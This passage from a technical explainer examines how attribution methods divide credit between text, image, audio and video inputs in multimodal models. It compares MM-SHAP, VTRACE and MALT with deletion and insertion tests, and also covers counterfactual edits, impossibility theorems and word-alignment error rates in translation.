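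Because the averaging comes before the absolute values, an input that helps one word and hinders another can disappear. Suppose a model receives a photograph and the one-word prompt "fruit", and writes "green banana". With invented scores, "fruit" makes "green" less likely and "banana" more likely:

| | "green" | "banana" | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "fruit" | −1 | 1 | |
| Score of photograph | 3 | 3 | |
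| Ratio for "fruit" | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ratio for photograph | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The text share is 0% and the image share is 100%, although "fruit" affected both words. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 25% and 75%.

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) avoids the cancellation by adding up absolute scores over all the output words. But it doesn't first put the words on a common scale, so words with large scores influence the result more. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that they can't show that their way of averaging is the best.

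They tested four models with 7 billion parameters each, using 100 examples from each dataset. For VQA, a set of questions about photographs, the image shares were:

| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% | 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% | 17% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% | 17% |

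Text therefore accounted for 85–97% of the contribution to the answers. The image share was larger for explanations than for answers in all four models, though only slightly in mPLUG-Owl3. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the increase is greater when models reason before answering than when they explain afterwards, but on these questions that is true of only two of the four models.

Explanations may depend more on the image because they mention details that the question doesn't contain. But some of the increase could come from the averaging. Explanations are longer than answers, so positive and negative ratios have more chances to cancel. If they cancel more often for text tokens than for patches, the image share will rise even if the model relies on the image no more than it does for answers.

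Parcalabescu and Frank argue that length isn't the reason, because they use similar numbers of text tokens and image patches. That controls for input length, but the cancellation happens across the output words.

The same ratios can show whether a model relies on the same inputs when it answers and when it explains. CC-SHAP compares the average ratios for the answer (aⱼ) with those for the explanation (eⱼ), using their cosine similarity:

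CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼeⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ eⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the inputs contribute in the same proportions, 0 if the contributions are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposite. CC-SHAP keeps the signs of the contributions and compares individual inputs. An answer and an explanation can therefore have the same image share but a low CC-SHAP score if they depend on different patches.

For explanations given after the answer on VQA, the average score was 0.43 for mPLUG-Owl3, 0.22 for BakLLaVA, 0.12 for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and −0.07 for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. If a model says the paint on a street is yellow and explains that this is due to construction, the answer and the explanation can reasonably depend on different parts of the picture.

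### How the grouping changes the share

In the earlier green banana example, the Shapley values were 3 nats for "colour", 0 for "banana" and 2.5 for the photograph, which gives the image 45% of the credit. Treating the two words as a single input raises its share to 50%.

Dividing the photograph can change its share much more when the scores have different signs. Suppose we split it into two patches that score 4 and −1.5. The signed scores still add up to 2.5, so the photograph's share stays at 45%. With absolute values, the photograph contributes 5.5 and the text 3, which raises its share to 65%.

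Signed shares avoid this problem but are harder to read, since they can be negative or exceed 100%. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which studies models that sort inputs into categories, keeps the signed effects and reports the joint effect separately. For the banana, this method gives 2 nats for the prompt alone, 2 for the photograph alone and 1.5 that require both. Shares of 50% each would hide the joint effect, which is 27% of the gain.

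Splitting joint effects can also make an essential image look unimportant. Suppose a model can answer a nine-word question only if it has all nine words and the one image patch that shows the answer. Shapley values give each of these ten inputs a tenth of the gain, so the text share is 90%, although the gain would be zero without the patch. If the patch is divided into nine smaller ones and the model needs them all, the text share falls to 50%.

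Text shares are often high, perhaps partly because most of the words in a question may be necessary, while the answer is visible in only a small part of the picture.

### How the number of tokens changes the share

MM-SHAP tries to balance the text and the image by dividing the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer. Most examples had 16 patches in tests of older models and 36 in tests of models that write text, where the prompts were longer. This prevents an image from getting a large share simply because it has hundreds of tokens. But a longer question about the same photograph can change how the photograph is divided, and therefore its share.

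The number of inputs also affects the error. Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the Shapley values of n inputs from only 2n + 1 random coalitions. An irrelevant token may then get a score slightly above or below zero, and taking the absolute value counts either error as a contribution. If the scores were only errors of similar size, equal numbers of text tokens and patches would produce shares of about 50%. But Parcalabescu and Frank report that the number of coalitions has very little effect on averages over a dataset, so such errors probably don't explain their main results.

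Researchers also have to decide which tokens to count. MM-SHAP gives no credit to special tokens that combine information from both modalities. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which measures how much sound and video contribute to speech recognition, leaves out the prompt as well. Its shares therefore compare sound with video but can't show how much either contributed relative to the prompt.

Pollard and Wray calculated shares in two ways for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Their inputs fall into three groups: video frames, words in the question and words in the answer options. Modality contribution uses the total for each group, and per-feature contribution uses the average:

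modality contribution of video = Σ |φ| over the frames / Σ |φ| over all inputs

per-feature contribution of video = M_V / (M_V + M_Q + M_A)

Here M_V, M_Q and M_A are the average absolute scores of a frame, a question word and an answer word. They tested six models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. For two datasets of videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint, the video shares were:

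| Model | Frames | EgoSchema, total | EgoSchema, per feature | HD-EPIC, total | HD-EPIC, per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 31% | 9% | 19% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | 34% | 55% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 17% | 27% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 18% | 13% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 36% | 17% |

On EgoSchema, VideoLLaMA3 has the highest video share of the six models by one measure and the second-lowest by the other. Averaging raises the video share for models that process few frames and lowers it for models that process many.

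Shapley values divide credit among interchangeable inputs, and neighbouring video frames often show nearly the same thing. Taking twice as many frames from the same clip could therefore halve the average score per frame without reducing the video's effect on the answer. This weakens Pollard and Wray's inference from the low per-feature scores that models undervalue video frames compared with text. Totals can instead overstate the video's effect, because many small scores, including errors, can add up to a large share.

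Pollard and Wray also added between 5 and 20 wrong answer options to questions. As they added more, the per-feature contribution of the options fell, while those of the video and question rose. They suggest that extra options make models depend more on the video. That may be true, but some of the change could be arithmetic, because words from irrelevant options lower the average for answer words, which automatically raises the other two shares.

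Even the total video share doesn't closely track how much a model's accuracy depends on the video. Blanking the video lowered accuracy on EgoSchema by 26 percentage points for both LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3, although their total video shares were 15% and 30%, respectively.

Cascone and colleagues found a similar reversal with MALT, which splits a word's logit among the positions that the model reads. Video contributed more than audio in all nine of their models. But when they divided each contribution by the number of video or audio positions, audio came out ahead in eight of them. These are the results for words describing sounds, such as "crying", in three of the models:

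| Model | Video, share of logit | Audio, share of logit | Video, logit units per 1,000 positions | Audio, logit units per 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 26% | 9% | 0.51 | 1.83 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 20% | 4% | 0.62 | 15.91 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 18% | 12% | 5.04 | 1.52 |

VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV is the exception. Its figures suggest that it has about twice as many audio positions as video positions, while the other two have far more video positions. Cascone and colleagues say that the per-position figure doesn't measure a modality's importance. It may help in deciding where a model could save tokens, but taking up few positions doesn't make a sound more important.

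### Rescaling image scores in VTRACE

Shares can also help rank words and patches together. VTRACE, the method by Yuan and colleagues that adds up the paths between tokens, produces scores without a unit, so an image score of 2 and a text score of 2 may represent effects of different sizes. Yuan and colleagues found that attribution methods often rank relevant patches below punctuation and the letters of answer options. In one example, where a model correctly counted two dogs, VTRACE had seven image patches among its ten highest-ranked tokens, while two earlier methods had none.

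To correct the scale, VTRACE replaces the image, the text and then both with padding. It measures how far the log-probability of the original response falls each time, which gives D_I, D_T and D_IT. It then splits the joint effect with a Shapley value for two inputs:

φ_I = ½(D_I + D_IT − D_T)

φ_T = ½(D_T + D_IT − D_I)

The image share is s = φ_I / (φ_I + φ_T). VTRACE leaves the text scores unchanged and multiplies every image score by

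λ = [s / (1 − s)] × (sum of text scores / sum of image scores)

In the banana example, removing either the prompt or the photograph loses 3.5 nats, and removing both loses 5.5. Both Shapley values are ½(3.5 + 5.5 − 3.5) = 2.75, so s is 50%. If the original scores add up to 8 for the text and 2 for the image, λ is 4, which raises the image total to 8. A patch that scored 0.5 now scores 2 and ranks above a word that scored 1.5.

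Rescaling helped modestly in Yuan and colleagues' tests on six benchmarks. When they restored the highest-ranked words and patches first, rescaling raised the recovery score from 0.602 to 0.610. When they removed those inputs first, it lowered the corresponding score from 0.200 to 0.187, where lower is better.

The method also skips the rescaling if either modality's contribution is zero or negative, which leaves words and patches on their original scales. Because VTRACE measures the image share on the whole response, it may use the wrong balance for a single word, such as a colour word that depends almost entirely on the picture.

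### Comparing shares

Shares are most useful for comparing models or tasks under one fixed protocol, with the same grouping, replacements for missing inputs and treatment of signs. For example, ALBEF's average text share on VALSE was 56.0% when it was trained to find described objects and 62.4% when it was trained to answer questions. Since the test was the same, the difference is reasonable evidence that training changed the balance between text and image.

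The comparison between older and newer models is weaker. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that models that write text depend much more on text than the older models did, with text shares around 90% instead of 50%. Some of that gap could come from differences in how the models were tested. The newer models had longer prompts, which included instructions and, in multiple-choice tests, lettered options. The number of image patches also differed, and the newer models' scores measured the probability of a written token instead of how well a caption fitted a picture.

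Comparing how much a model uses text and images requires a common unit of use for words and patches, and the result changes with the unit chosen. A text share of 67% therefore doesn't mean that the model uses text twice as much as images. A high text share also doesn't mean that the model guessed the answer from learned expectations. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) examines such guessing by comparing a model's predictions with those from the text alone.

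One of Parcalabescu and Frank's tests shows how misleading the ratio can be. They gave the four newer models a photograph and two captions and asked which caption was correct. The text shares were 87–96%, yet the models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases, which would be very hard without the photograph unless the wrong captions were implausible.

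## Whether the scores predict what happens when inputs are removed

A modality share shows how a method divides the credit, but the method may divide it wrongly. One check is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. If a method gives one patch most of the credit for "dog", but the model is just as likely to write "dog" without that patch, either the score is misleading or the removal didn't work as intended, and it isn't easy to tell which.

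Yuan and colleagues point out that there are no labels for faithfulness, since nobody knows in advance which patches and words a response depended on. Researchers usually use removal tests instead.

### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, researchers rank the input tokens by score, remove them from highest to lowest and record how likely the original output is after each step. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the tokens in the same order. Yuan and colleagues keep the output fixed by teacher forcing and measure its likelihood as

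f(X) = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p(y_t | X, y₁ … y_{t−1})]

where X is the changed input. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or 1 divided by the perplexity. They rescale it so that the original input scores 1 and the fully removed input scores 0:

r_k = (f_k − f_removed) / (f_original − f_removed)

The result of the test is the area under the curve of r. With K equal steps it is

AUC = (1/K) × (½r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{K−1} + ½r_K)

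A good ranking has a low area for deletion, because the likelihood falls early, and a high area for insertion, because it recovers early.

Take the photograph of the brown dog again, with two patches and the prompt "Which animal". The row sums in the first section ranked the inputs as dog patch, "animal", sofa patch, "Which". With invented likelihoods for the answer "brown dog", the tests might go like this:

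| Token removed or restored | f, deletion | r, deletion | f, insertion | r, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dog patch | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| "animal" | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Sofa patch | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| "Which" | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The deletion area is (0.5 + 0.21 + 0.04) / 4 ≈ 0.19, and the insertion area is (0.40 + 0.85 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.69. Reversing the ranking would swap the two areas.

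In the insertion column, the likelihood reaches 0.54 and then drops to 0.52 when "Which" is added back, but r stays at 1 because Yuan and colleagues allow the insertion curve only to rise and the deletion curve only to fall. This smoothing hides any input that makes the answer less likely. It also hides the pattern that Chen and colleagues designed EAGLE to detect, where a word's probability rises and then falls as more of the image is restored.

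The ranking also uses absolute scores. If a method correctly gives an input a large negative score, that input goes near the top of the list. Removing it raises the likelihood, but the smoothed curve doesn't change, so the step is wasted. This could put signed methods such as AttnLRP at a disadvantage to VTRACE, whose scores are never negative.

These areas depend only on how the scores rank the tokens, so scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same areas as the row sums of 3.10, 1.10, 0.40 and −0.10. A second measure, magnitude aligned scoring (MAS), also compares the sizes of the scores with the changes in likelihood. After the dog patch is removed, 34% of the total absolute score remains but only 21% of the likelihood. MAS adds such gaps to the deletion curve, which raises its area from 0.19 to 0.24, and subtracts them from the insertion curve.

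### VTRACE and seven other methods

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE, which adds up the paths between tokens, on responses from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to six visual reasoning benchmarks. They applied every method to the same responses, including the written reasoning. They removed words and image tokens from one combined ranking in the joint setting, and only image tokens in the image-only setting. They removed tokens in up to 20 groups, replacing words with padding and blurring the parts of the picture covered by the selected image tokens.

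Of the seven other methods, ReAGent replaces input tokens with plausible alternatives and measures the effect, and HETA adds second derivatives to ordinary gradients. IFR measures direct contributions to the output. FlowTracer and FlashTrace follow contributions back through the reasoning, and Attention Rollout and AttnLRP work as described earlier. These are averages over the six benchmarks:

| Method | Joint insertion ↑ | Joint deletion ↓ | Image insertion ↑ | Image deletion ↓ |
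|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.375 | 0.331 | 0.509 | 0.454 |
| HETA | 0.514 | 0.269 | 0.524 | 0.449 |
| FlowTracer | 0.526 | 0.253 | 0.563 | 0.397 |
| IFR | 0.536 | 0.249 | 0.577 | 0.389 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.533 | 0.290 | 0.584 | 0.414 |
| AttnLRP | 0.549 | 0.240 | 0.585 | 0.376 |
| FlashTrace | 0.573 | 0.224 | 0.585 | 0.382 |
| VTRACE | 0.614 | 0.182 | 0.636 | 0.338 |

VTRACE ranked first on every benchmark, in both settings and on both measures. Compared with the next-best method on each benchmark, it raised joint insertion by 7.1% and lowered joint deletion by 18.0%. In the image-only setting, it raised insertion by 6.8% and lowered deletion by 9.3%.

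Some of the gaps among the other methods are small. Attention Rollout matched AttnLRP and FlashTrace on image insertion even though it ignores the content that attention passes on, but it did worse on deletion. The seven methods don't include a random ranking, which would have shown what scores are possible without any information about which inputs matter.

The results mostly carry over to other models. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test on three benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-4B and two sizes of InternVL3.5. By my count, VTRACE came first in 33 of the 36 area comparisons and trailed by less than 0.01 in the other three.

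VTRACE did about as well on wrong answers as on right ones, with joint insertion scores of 0.640 and 0.626. A faithful method should behave this way, because it should find what the model relied on even when that was the wrong thing.

### When the method and the test measure the same thing

VTRACE's scores already use some of the information that the joint test measures. Its rescaling step uses the fall in the response's log-probability when each modality is missing, and the test measures the likelihood of the same response after removing tokens.

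The ablations, in which Yuan and colleagues switched off one component at a time, show how much this matters:

| Version of VTRACE | Joint insertion ↑ | Joint deletion ↓ | Image insertion ↑ | Image deletion ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.610 | 0.187 | 0.631 | 0.327 |
| Without rescaling | 0.602 | 0.200 | 0.631 | 0.327 |
| Without subtracting the modality average | 0.599 | 0.200 | 0.625 | 0.340 |
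| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 | 0.578 | 0.362 |

VTRACE also leads in the image-only results, which rescaling can't affect because it multiplies every image score by the same number. In the joint setting, rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of VTRACE's lead over FlashTrace on insertion and a third on deletion. The version that kept the rescaling but dropped the indirect paths scored 0.470 on joint insertion, worse than six of the seven other methods, so measuring the right quantity in advance isn't enough to do well.

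The overlap is also incomplete, because rescaling replaces the image with padding while the test only blurs it. A blurred image still contains some information, so the image may matter less in the test than in the rescaling, which would count against VTRACE.

EAGLE is much more closely tied to its test, because it orders regions by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. On captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Chen and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.46, against 0.51 and 0.55 for two gradient methods. This is good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that EAGLE reveals anything else about the model. Someone who only wants to know which regions to remove may not need anything else.

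### Removing sound and video

Cascone and colleagues used a different test for MALT, which splits a word's logit among the positions the model reads. Nine models captioned up to 300 videos each. The researchers then replaced either the sound with silence or the video with black frames, and measured how far the logits fell for words naming sounds ("crying") and their sources ("baby"). MALT's scores came from the original run, so this tests whether they predict the effect of removing an input.

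In the table, sign agreement is the percentage of words for which the contribution and the fall in the logit had the same sign, excluding very small values. Order agreement is the percentage for which the modality with the larger contribution also caused the larger fall when removed.

| Model | Sign, video | Sign, audio | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 91% | 91% | 82% |
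| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 92% | 43% | 90% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59% | 44% | 57% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 94% | 91% | 82% |
| Ola-7B | 65% | 81% | 68% |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 77% | 54% | 77% |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 91% | 61% | 82% |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 88% | 65% | 79% |

Some of the high figures are less impressive because a fixed guess would also score well. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, always guessing that black frames lower the logit would be right for 94% of words, slightly more often than MALT. Always guessing that video matters more than audio would give 85% order agreement.

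To correct for this, Cascone and colleagues also weighted two groups of words equally, those for which video mattered more and those for which audio mattered more. A constant guess then scores 50%. MALT scored 76% for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 74% for VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV, so it predicts better than a constant guess for those two models. It scored 48% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Methods that use only the size of attention weights and values scored 50–55% on the first two models, because they ranked video above audio for almost every word.

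### Other sources take over

Audio sign agreement for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B is only 48%, no better than a coin toss. Yet the correlation between the audio contribution and the fall in the logit is 0.82, so words with larger audio contributions did lose more. MALT can split the logit again after the removal, which shows how both can be true. For words naming the source of a sound, the average changes in logit units were:

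| Term | Sound replaced by silence | Video replaced by black frames |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | −0.66 | +3.17 |
| Video | +0.69 | −7.02 |
| Prompt | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Generated prefix | +0.12 | +1.36 |
| Non-source terms | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| Whole logit | +0.06 | −3.30 |

Without the sound, audio contributed less, but video contributed more by almost the same amount. The logit hardly changed, and its sign was close to random. Someone who looked only at the logit would conclude that the model had ignored the sound.

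Video made up for missing sound in six of the nine models, and audio made up for missing video in nearly every case. Some of this apparent compensation may occur only because the network rescales its vectors to a standard size, so when one part shrinks, the others can grow even if their content stays the same.

In all nine models, the generated prefix also contributed more after either removal. The words already written still carry information from the original input, as "brown" does before "dog". In video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B, black frames cut the video's contribution to source words by 7.20 units, but the prefix offset 3.86 of those units, more than half. The test therefore measures the effect of removing the video at one step of the caption.

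One way to account for sources that can replace each other is to average over both orders of removal, as a Shapley value does. The effect of silencing the audio is then averaged over cases where the video is intact and cases where it is already blacked out. With this measure, audio sign agreement for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B rises from 48% to 95%, but the correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.48. The scores therefore predict the direction of the averaged effect better, but are worse at predicting which words it affects most.

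### When removal makes a word's logit rise

In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the median logit of the tested words was 106.75 with the original video and sound. It rose to 129.38 after Cascone and colleagues replaced them with a black screen and silence. If a higher logit meant stronger support from the input, a silent black screen would support words like "baby" and "crying" better than a video of a crying baby does.

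Cascone and colleagues conclude that the replacements are not neutral for this model. A simpler explanation may also be that the unfamiliar input raises every logit, which could produce the 22.6 extra units while the probability of "baby" falls. This is possible because the test tracks only the chosen word's logit, without comparing it to the strongest alternative's, which would cancel any shared rise.

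The audio test was repeated with quiet white noise instead of silence. For words naming sources, silence raised the average logit by 1.20, while noise lowered it by 2.15. For words naming sounds, silence raised it by 2.98 and noise by 3.54. The choice of replacement can therefore reverse the sign of the effect. With either replacement, MALT's scores had almost no correlation with the changes in logit.

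### What to put in the place of a missing input

A model always needs some input, so removing part of it means replacing that part with something else. All the tests above therefore measure the combined effect of losing the original input and adding the replacement.

Padding tokens keep the sequence length the same, but a model's training data may never have included hundreds of them in place of an image. Attention masking avoids this by preventing the model from attending to the removed tokens. But each head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weights on the remaining tokens increase.

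In the earlier one-head example, the start-of-text marker contributes nothing to "dog", but masking it raises the weight of the dog patch from 0.30 to 0.75 and that of "animal" from 0.10 to 0.25. Their joint contribution to "dog" then rises from 1.5 to 3.75. This may partly explain why LLaVA-OneVision named more fruits correctly when Gupta and colleagues blocked a similar marker.

Ge and colleagues note that none of their models had seen a uniform image in training, although a black or grey image seems a more natural replacement. To check how much this mattered, they used a different document's picture instead. The image's gain rose from 0.82 to 0.89 nats per token for the model with a pretrained encoder and fell from 0.10 to 0.09 for the model without one. These changes are slight and leave the order of the two models the same, which is reassuring for comparisons this large.

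A real but unrelated picture can mislead the model, in which case the gain includes the harm from the wrong picture as well as the help from the right one. Averaging the predictions over many plausible pictures would come closer to the true text-only prediction described earlier, but each picture requires another run of the model.

Blurring or shuffling an image removes only some of its information. If the question is about the colour of a banana, a blurred patch is still green, so the test could find no effect and penalize a method for ranking that patch first. For the captions that Ge and colleagues scored with the encoder-based model, shuffling the image lowered the score only about half as much as replacing it with a grey one, because the model could still use some information in the pieces.

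Cascone and colleagues also avoided artificial inputs by swapping the soundtracks of 25 pairs of clips, so that a video of a frog might have the sound of a chainsaw. When Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned an event that was only in the audio, audio contributed an average of 5.90 logit units to the word and video contributed 0.00. For events that were only in the video, video contributed 8.32 and audio 0.19. In all six models that produced enough words for heard events to judge, audio contributed more to those words than video did. This test is more convincing than the silence test because the sound and the pictures are both real, although the combination is odd.

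### Generated counterfactuals

Another approach is to edit an input just enough to change the model's decision. *Which Modality Decides?* does this with Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which uses diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, to propose edits to the image and the text. CMA keeps edits that change the model's chosen category and gives priority to those closest to the original. It then runs the model on all four combinations of original and edited image and text to measure the effects of the image, the text and the two together.

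The main tests use classifiers whose reliance on each modality is known. One named the digit in a picture and another named a number in the text, so each needed only one modality. CMA identified the right modality for all 100 inputs to each classifier. MM-SHAP, which uses absolute Shapley values, was right for 28% of inputs to the picture classifier and 97% of inputs to the text classifier, so it mostly favoured text regardless of which modality mattered. InterSHAP, an older method that also separates joint effects, was right every time too, so this part of the task didn't require generated edits.

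The edits were more useful for finding the exact evidence. In one test, the researchers added a hospital marker to 6% of chest X-ray studies and trained a classifier to treat it as a sign of disease. They scored how well each method located the marker by dividing the overlap between the marker and the region the method identified by their combined area. CMA scored 0.84, and the best of the other methods scored 0.15. In one case, removing the marker changed the prediction from abnormal to normal, which is much easier for a radiologist to check than a percentage.

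CMA searches for edits that change the decision, so its results depend on which edits it finds. If a small change to the text is sufficient, CMA may leave the image unchanged, which makes the image's effect zero by construction even if the image also supported the answer. Averaging over several edits helps only if some of them change the image. The search also guides text edits more directly than image edits, and *Which Modality Decides?* acknowledges that this can affect which edits the search finds.

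A realistic edit also might not make medical sense. CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input and works on categories or multiple-choice answers, so nobody could use it in its current form to check each phrase of a written report.

### Limits that no replacement can fix

Even with a perfect replacement, a score can't predict everything about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are linear and complete (the scores add up to the change from the baseline), such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. The theorems apply when the models can represent a wide range of functions, as neural networks can, and the baseline is not too close to the real input.

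The theorems show that, in the worst case, using the scores alone to judge whether slightly raising an input would raise the output is no better than tossing a coin. The rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers can't add up to more than 100%.

An example with one input shows why. If the output goes from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 1, completeness requires the score to be 2. The score is the same whether the output is still rising when the input reaches 1 or has already peaked at 3 and started to fall.

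Something similar happens when one removes whole inputs. Here are two invented models with a word and a photograph as inputs, and their gains in nats:

| Inputs in place | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Word | −1 | 3 |
| Photograph | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

In both models, the word has a Shapley value of 1 and the photograph has a value of 3. However, removing the word lowers the gain by 3 nats in model A and raises it by 1 nat in model B. The Shapley values alone therefore can't be used to predict whether removing the word will lower or raise the gain.

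These results show that a positive score doesn't guarantee, in general, that a particular change would make the answer less likely. Scores may still be useful for the models people actually train, which may behave much better than the worst case. The deletion tests suggest that rankings often predict the effects of removal.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then testing it by running the model. A radiologist who wants to know whether "small effusion on the left" depends on the lower left lung can have someone replace that region of the image and score the phrase again. The result still depends on what replaces the region, but everyone can see what was used.

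Direct tests take many runs when nobody knows which inputs are likely to matter. With 256 image tokens, removing each one takes 256 runs, and removing every pair takes another 32,640. VTRACE ranks all the tokens in about a quarter of a second, so even an imperfect ranking is a quick way to choose which few removals to try.

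## Whether the scores agree with human alignments

Removal tests compare contribution scores with the model's own behaviour. Researchers also compare the scores with human alignments, such as a box someone has drawn around the dog in a photograph. Close agreement makes an explanation plausible. Whether it is also more likely to be faithful depends on how often models use the evidence people would use.

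### How people mark the source of a word

In translation, annotators draw links between the words of the original sentence and the words of its translation. A word can have several links, as when "diplomatic" and "relations" both link to one Chinese word (Li, 2022, *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*). For a captioned image, people can draw a box around the region that a phrase describes. For a question about a picture, they can produce a heat map of the regions that matter for the answer. For a recording, they can note when each sound starts and stops.

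Some links are debatable, so translation datasets often separate sure links from possible ones. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used 508 German–English sentence pairs with 10,534 links, 91% of them sure and 9% possible. The 9% roughly indicates how often annotators had doubts, but not how often two annotators would draw the same links.

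### Alignment error rate

The alignment error rate (AER) measures how far a set of predicted links departs from the human ones:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of predicted links, S is the set of sure links, and P is the set of all acceptable links, both sure and possible. |A ∩ S| is the number of links that A and S share. An AER of 0 is a perfect match.

Suppose the sure links are (1,1) and (2,2), with the source word first in each pair, and (3,2) is possible. The annotator is certain that the second output word corresponds to the second source word, and thinks that it may also correspond to the third. A method predicts (1,1), (3,2) and (3,3). One of these links is sure and two are acceptable, so

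AER = 1 − (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4

If the method had predicted only (1,1) and (2,2), the AER would be 0, because leaving out a possible link costs nothing.

To compare contribution scores with human alignments, researchers usually link each output word to its highest-scoring source word. This ignores the size of the scores, so a source word with 34% of the credit can get the same link as one with 98%. It also gives every output word a link, even those that a person would leave unlinked.

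### Attention and human links in translation

Early translation systems with attention seemed to learn by themselves which words corresponded, and many researchers assumed that attention weights showed which source word each output word came from. Ghader and Monz tested this on two German-to-English systems, only one of which used information about earlier steps when computing attention at each new step.

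The first system had an AER of 60% and the second 37%. GIZA++, an older program that learns word links statistically from many translated sentences, had 31%. The second system also translated better, which might suggest that attention should follow human links as closely as possible.

The results for individual word types don't support that. Attention differed from the human links almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns, by a measure that uses all the weights, yet the system predicted verbs better. Ghader and Monz conclude that translating a verb requires information from elsewhere in the sentence. For example, the choice between "come" and "comes" depends on the subject, even though an annotator would link the English verb only to the German verb.

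Something similar happens with "the man" and "l'homme", an example Li takes from the paper that introduced attention. A person would link "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme". But a translator can't choose the right form of the French article without knowing the noun, so a faithful score for "l'" should probably give "man" some credit.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, replaced attention weights with a measure of what each source word adds. The output of an attention layer is a sum of vectors, one for each source word and one for the translation so far. They give a vector more credit the closer it is to the sum:

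credit of word j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖)

Here y is the sum, Tⱼ is the vector from word j, and ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's components. The credits are then rescaled to add up to 1. For example, the vectors (3, 2) and (1, 0) add up to (4, 2), so their credits are 6 − 1 = 5 and 6 − 5 = 1, or 83% and 17% after rescaling.

They tested this on the same 508 sentence pairs, with a six-layer German–English model that they trained five times:

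| Score | Average AER |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7% |
| Length of the weighted value vector | 41.4% |
| The same, with two further parts of the layer included | 42.5% |
| Closeness to the sum | 38.8% |

The improvement over attention weights is much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was less than 2 points. However, the test used only the fifth layer, the second to last, because earlier work had found that the second-to-last layer tends to learn word links. The test doesn't evaluate the scores from Ferrando and colleagues' full method, ALTI+, which combines all the layers into a score for each input word.

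Attention weights did badly partly because the model often put large weights on the marker that ends the source sentence. In almost every layer, the weight on this marker rose with the contribution of the translation so far. The model seems to attend to the marker when it doesn't need the source. No annotator would link a word to the marker, so this counts as an error in the AER even though it is part of how the model works.

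### Better links from worse explanations

Li collected published error rates for the German–English set. They include several ways of finding links that have very different relations to the translation model:

| How the links are found | AER |
|---|---|
| Remove each source word and measure the change in the prediction | 42.8% |
| Attention in one layer while the model predicts the word | 32.6% |
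| GIZA++ | 18.7% |
| Attention while the model takes the word as input | 17.9% |
| A program trained with example word links | 11.4% |

The score in the first row is the closest to the gain of a single word, and it agrees least with human alignments. Some of that disagreement may come from removing a word, since the remaining words can make up for the missing one.

GIZA++ does much better without using the translation model at all, so its links can't explain how the model produced its translation.

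The 17.9% comes from a method that Yun Chen and colleagues published in 2020. Li describes it as the first of its kind to beat GIZA++. It uses the attention weights from the step after the model chooses a word, when that word becomes an input. Those weights match human links well, but they can't have influenced the choice of word because the model computed them afterwards. Gupta and colleagues found the same delay in attention to images.

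These figures come from different papers, so they are hard to compare exactly. For example, GIZA++ has an AER of 18.7% here and 31% in Ghader and Monz's test, although both used the same human links. Even so, the table makes it hard to treat a low AER as evidence that a method has found what caused the model to produce a word.

### Attribution maps as hints for another model

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, avoid human links because they may not reflect how information moves through a modern system. They test instead whether an attribution map helps a second model to translate:

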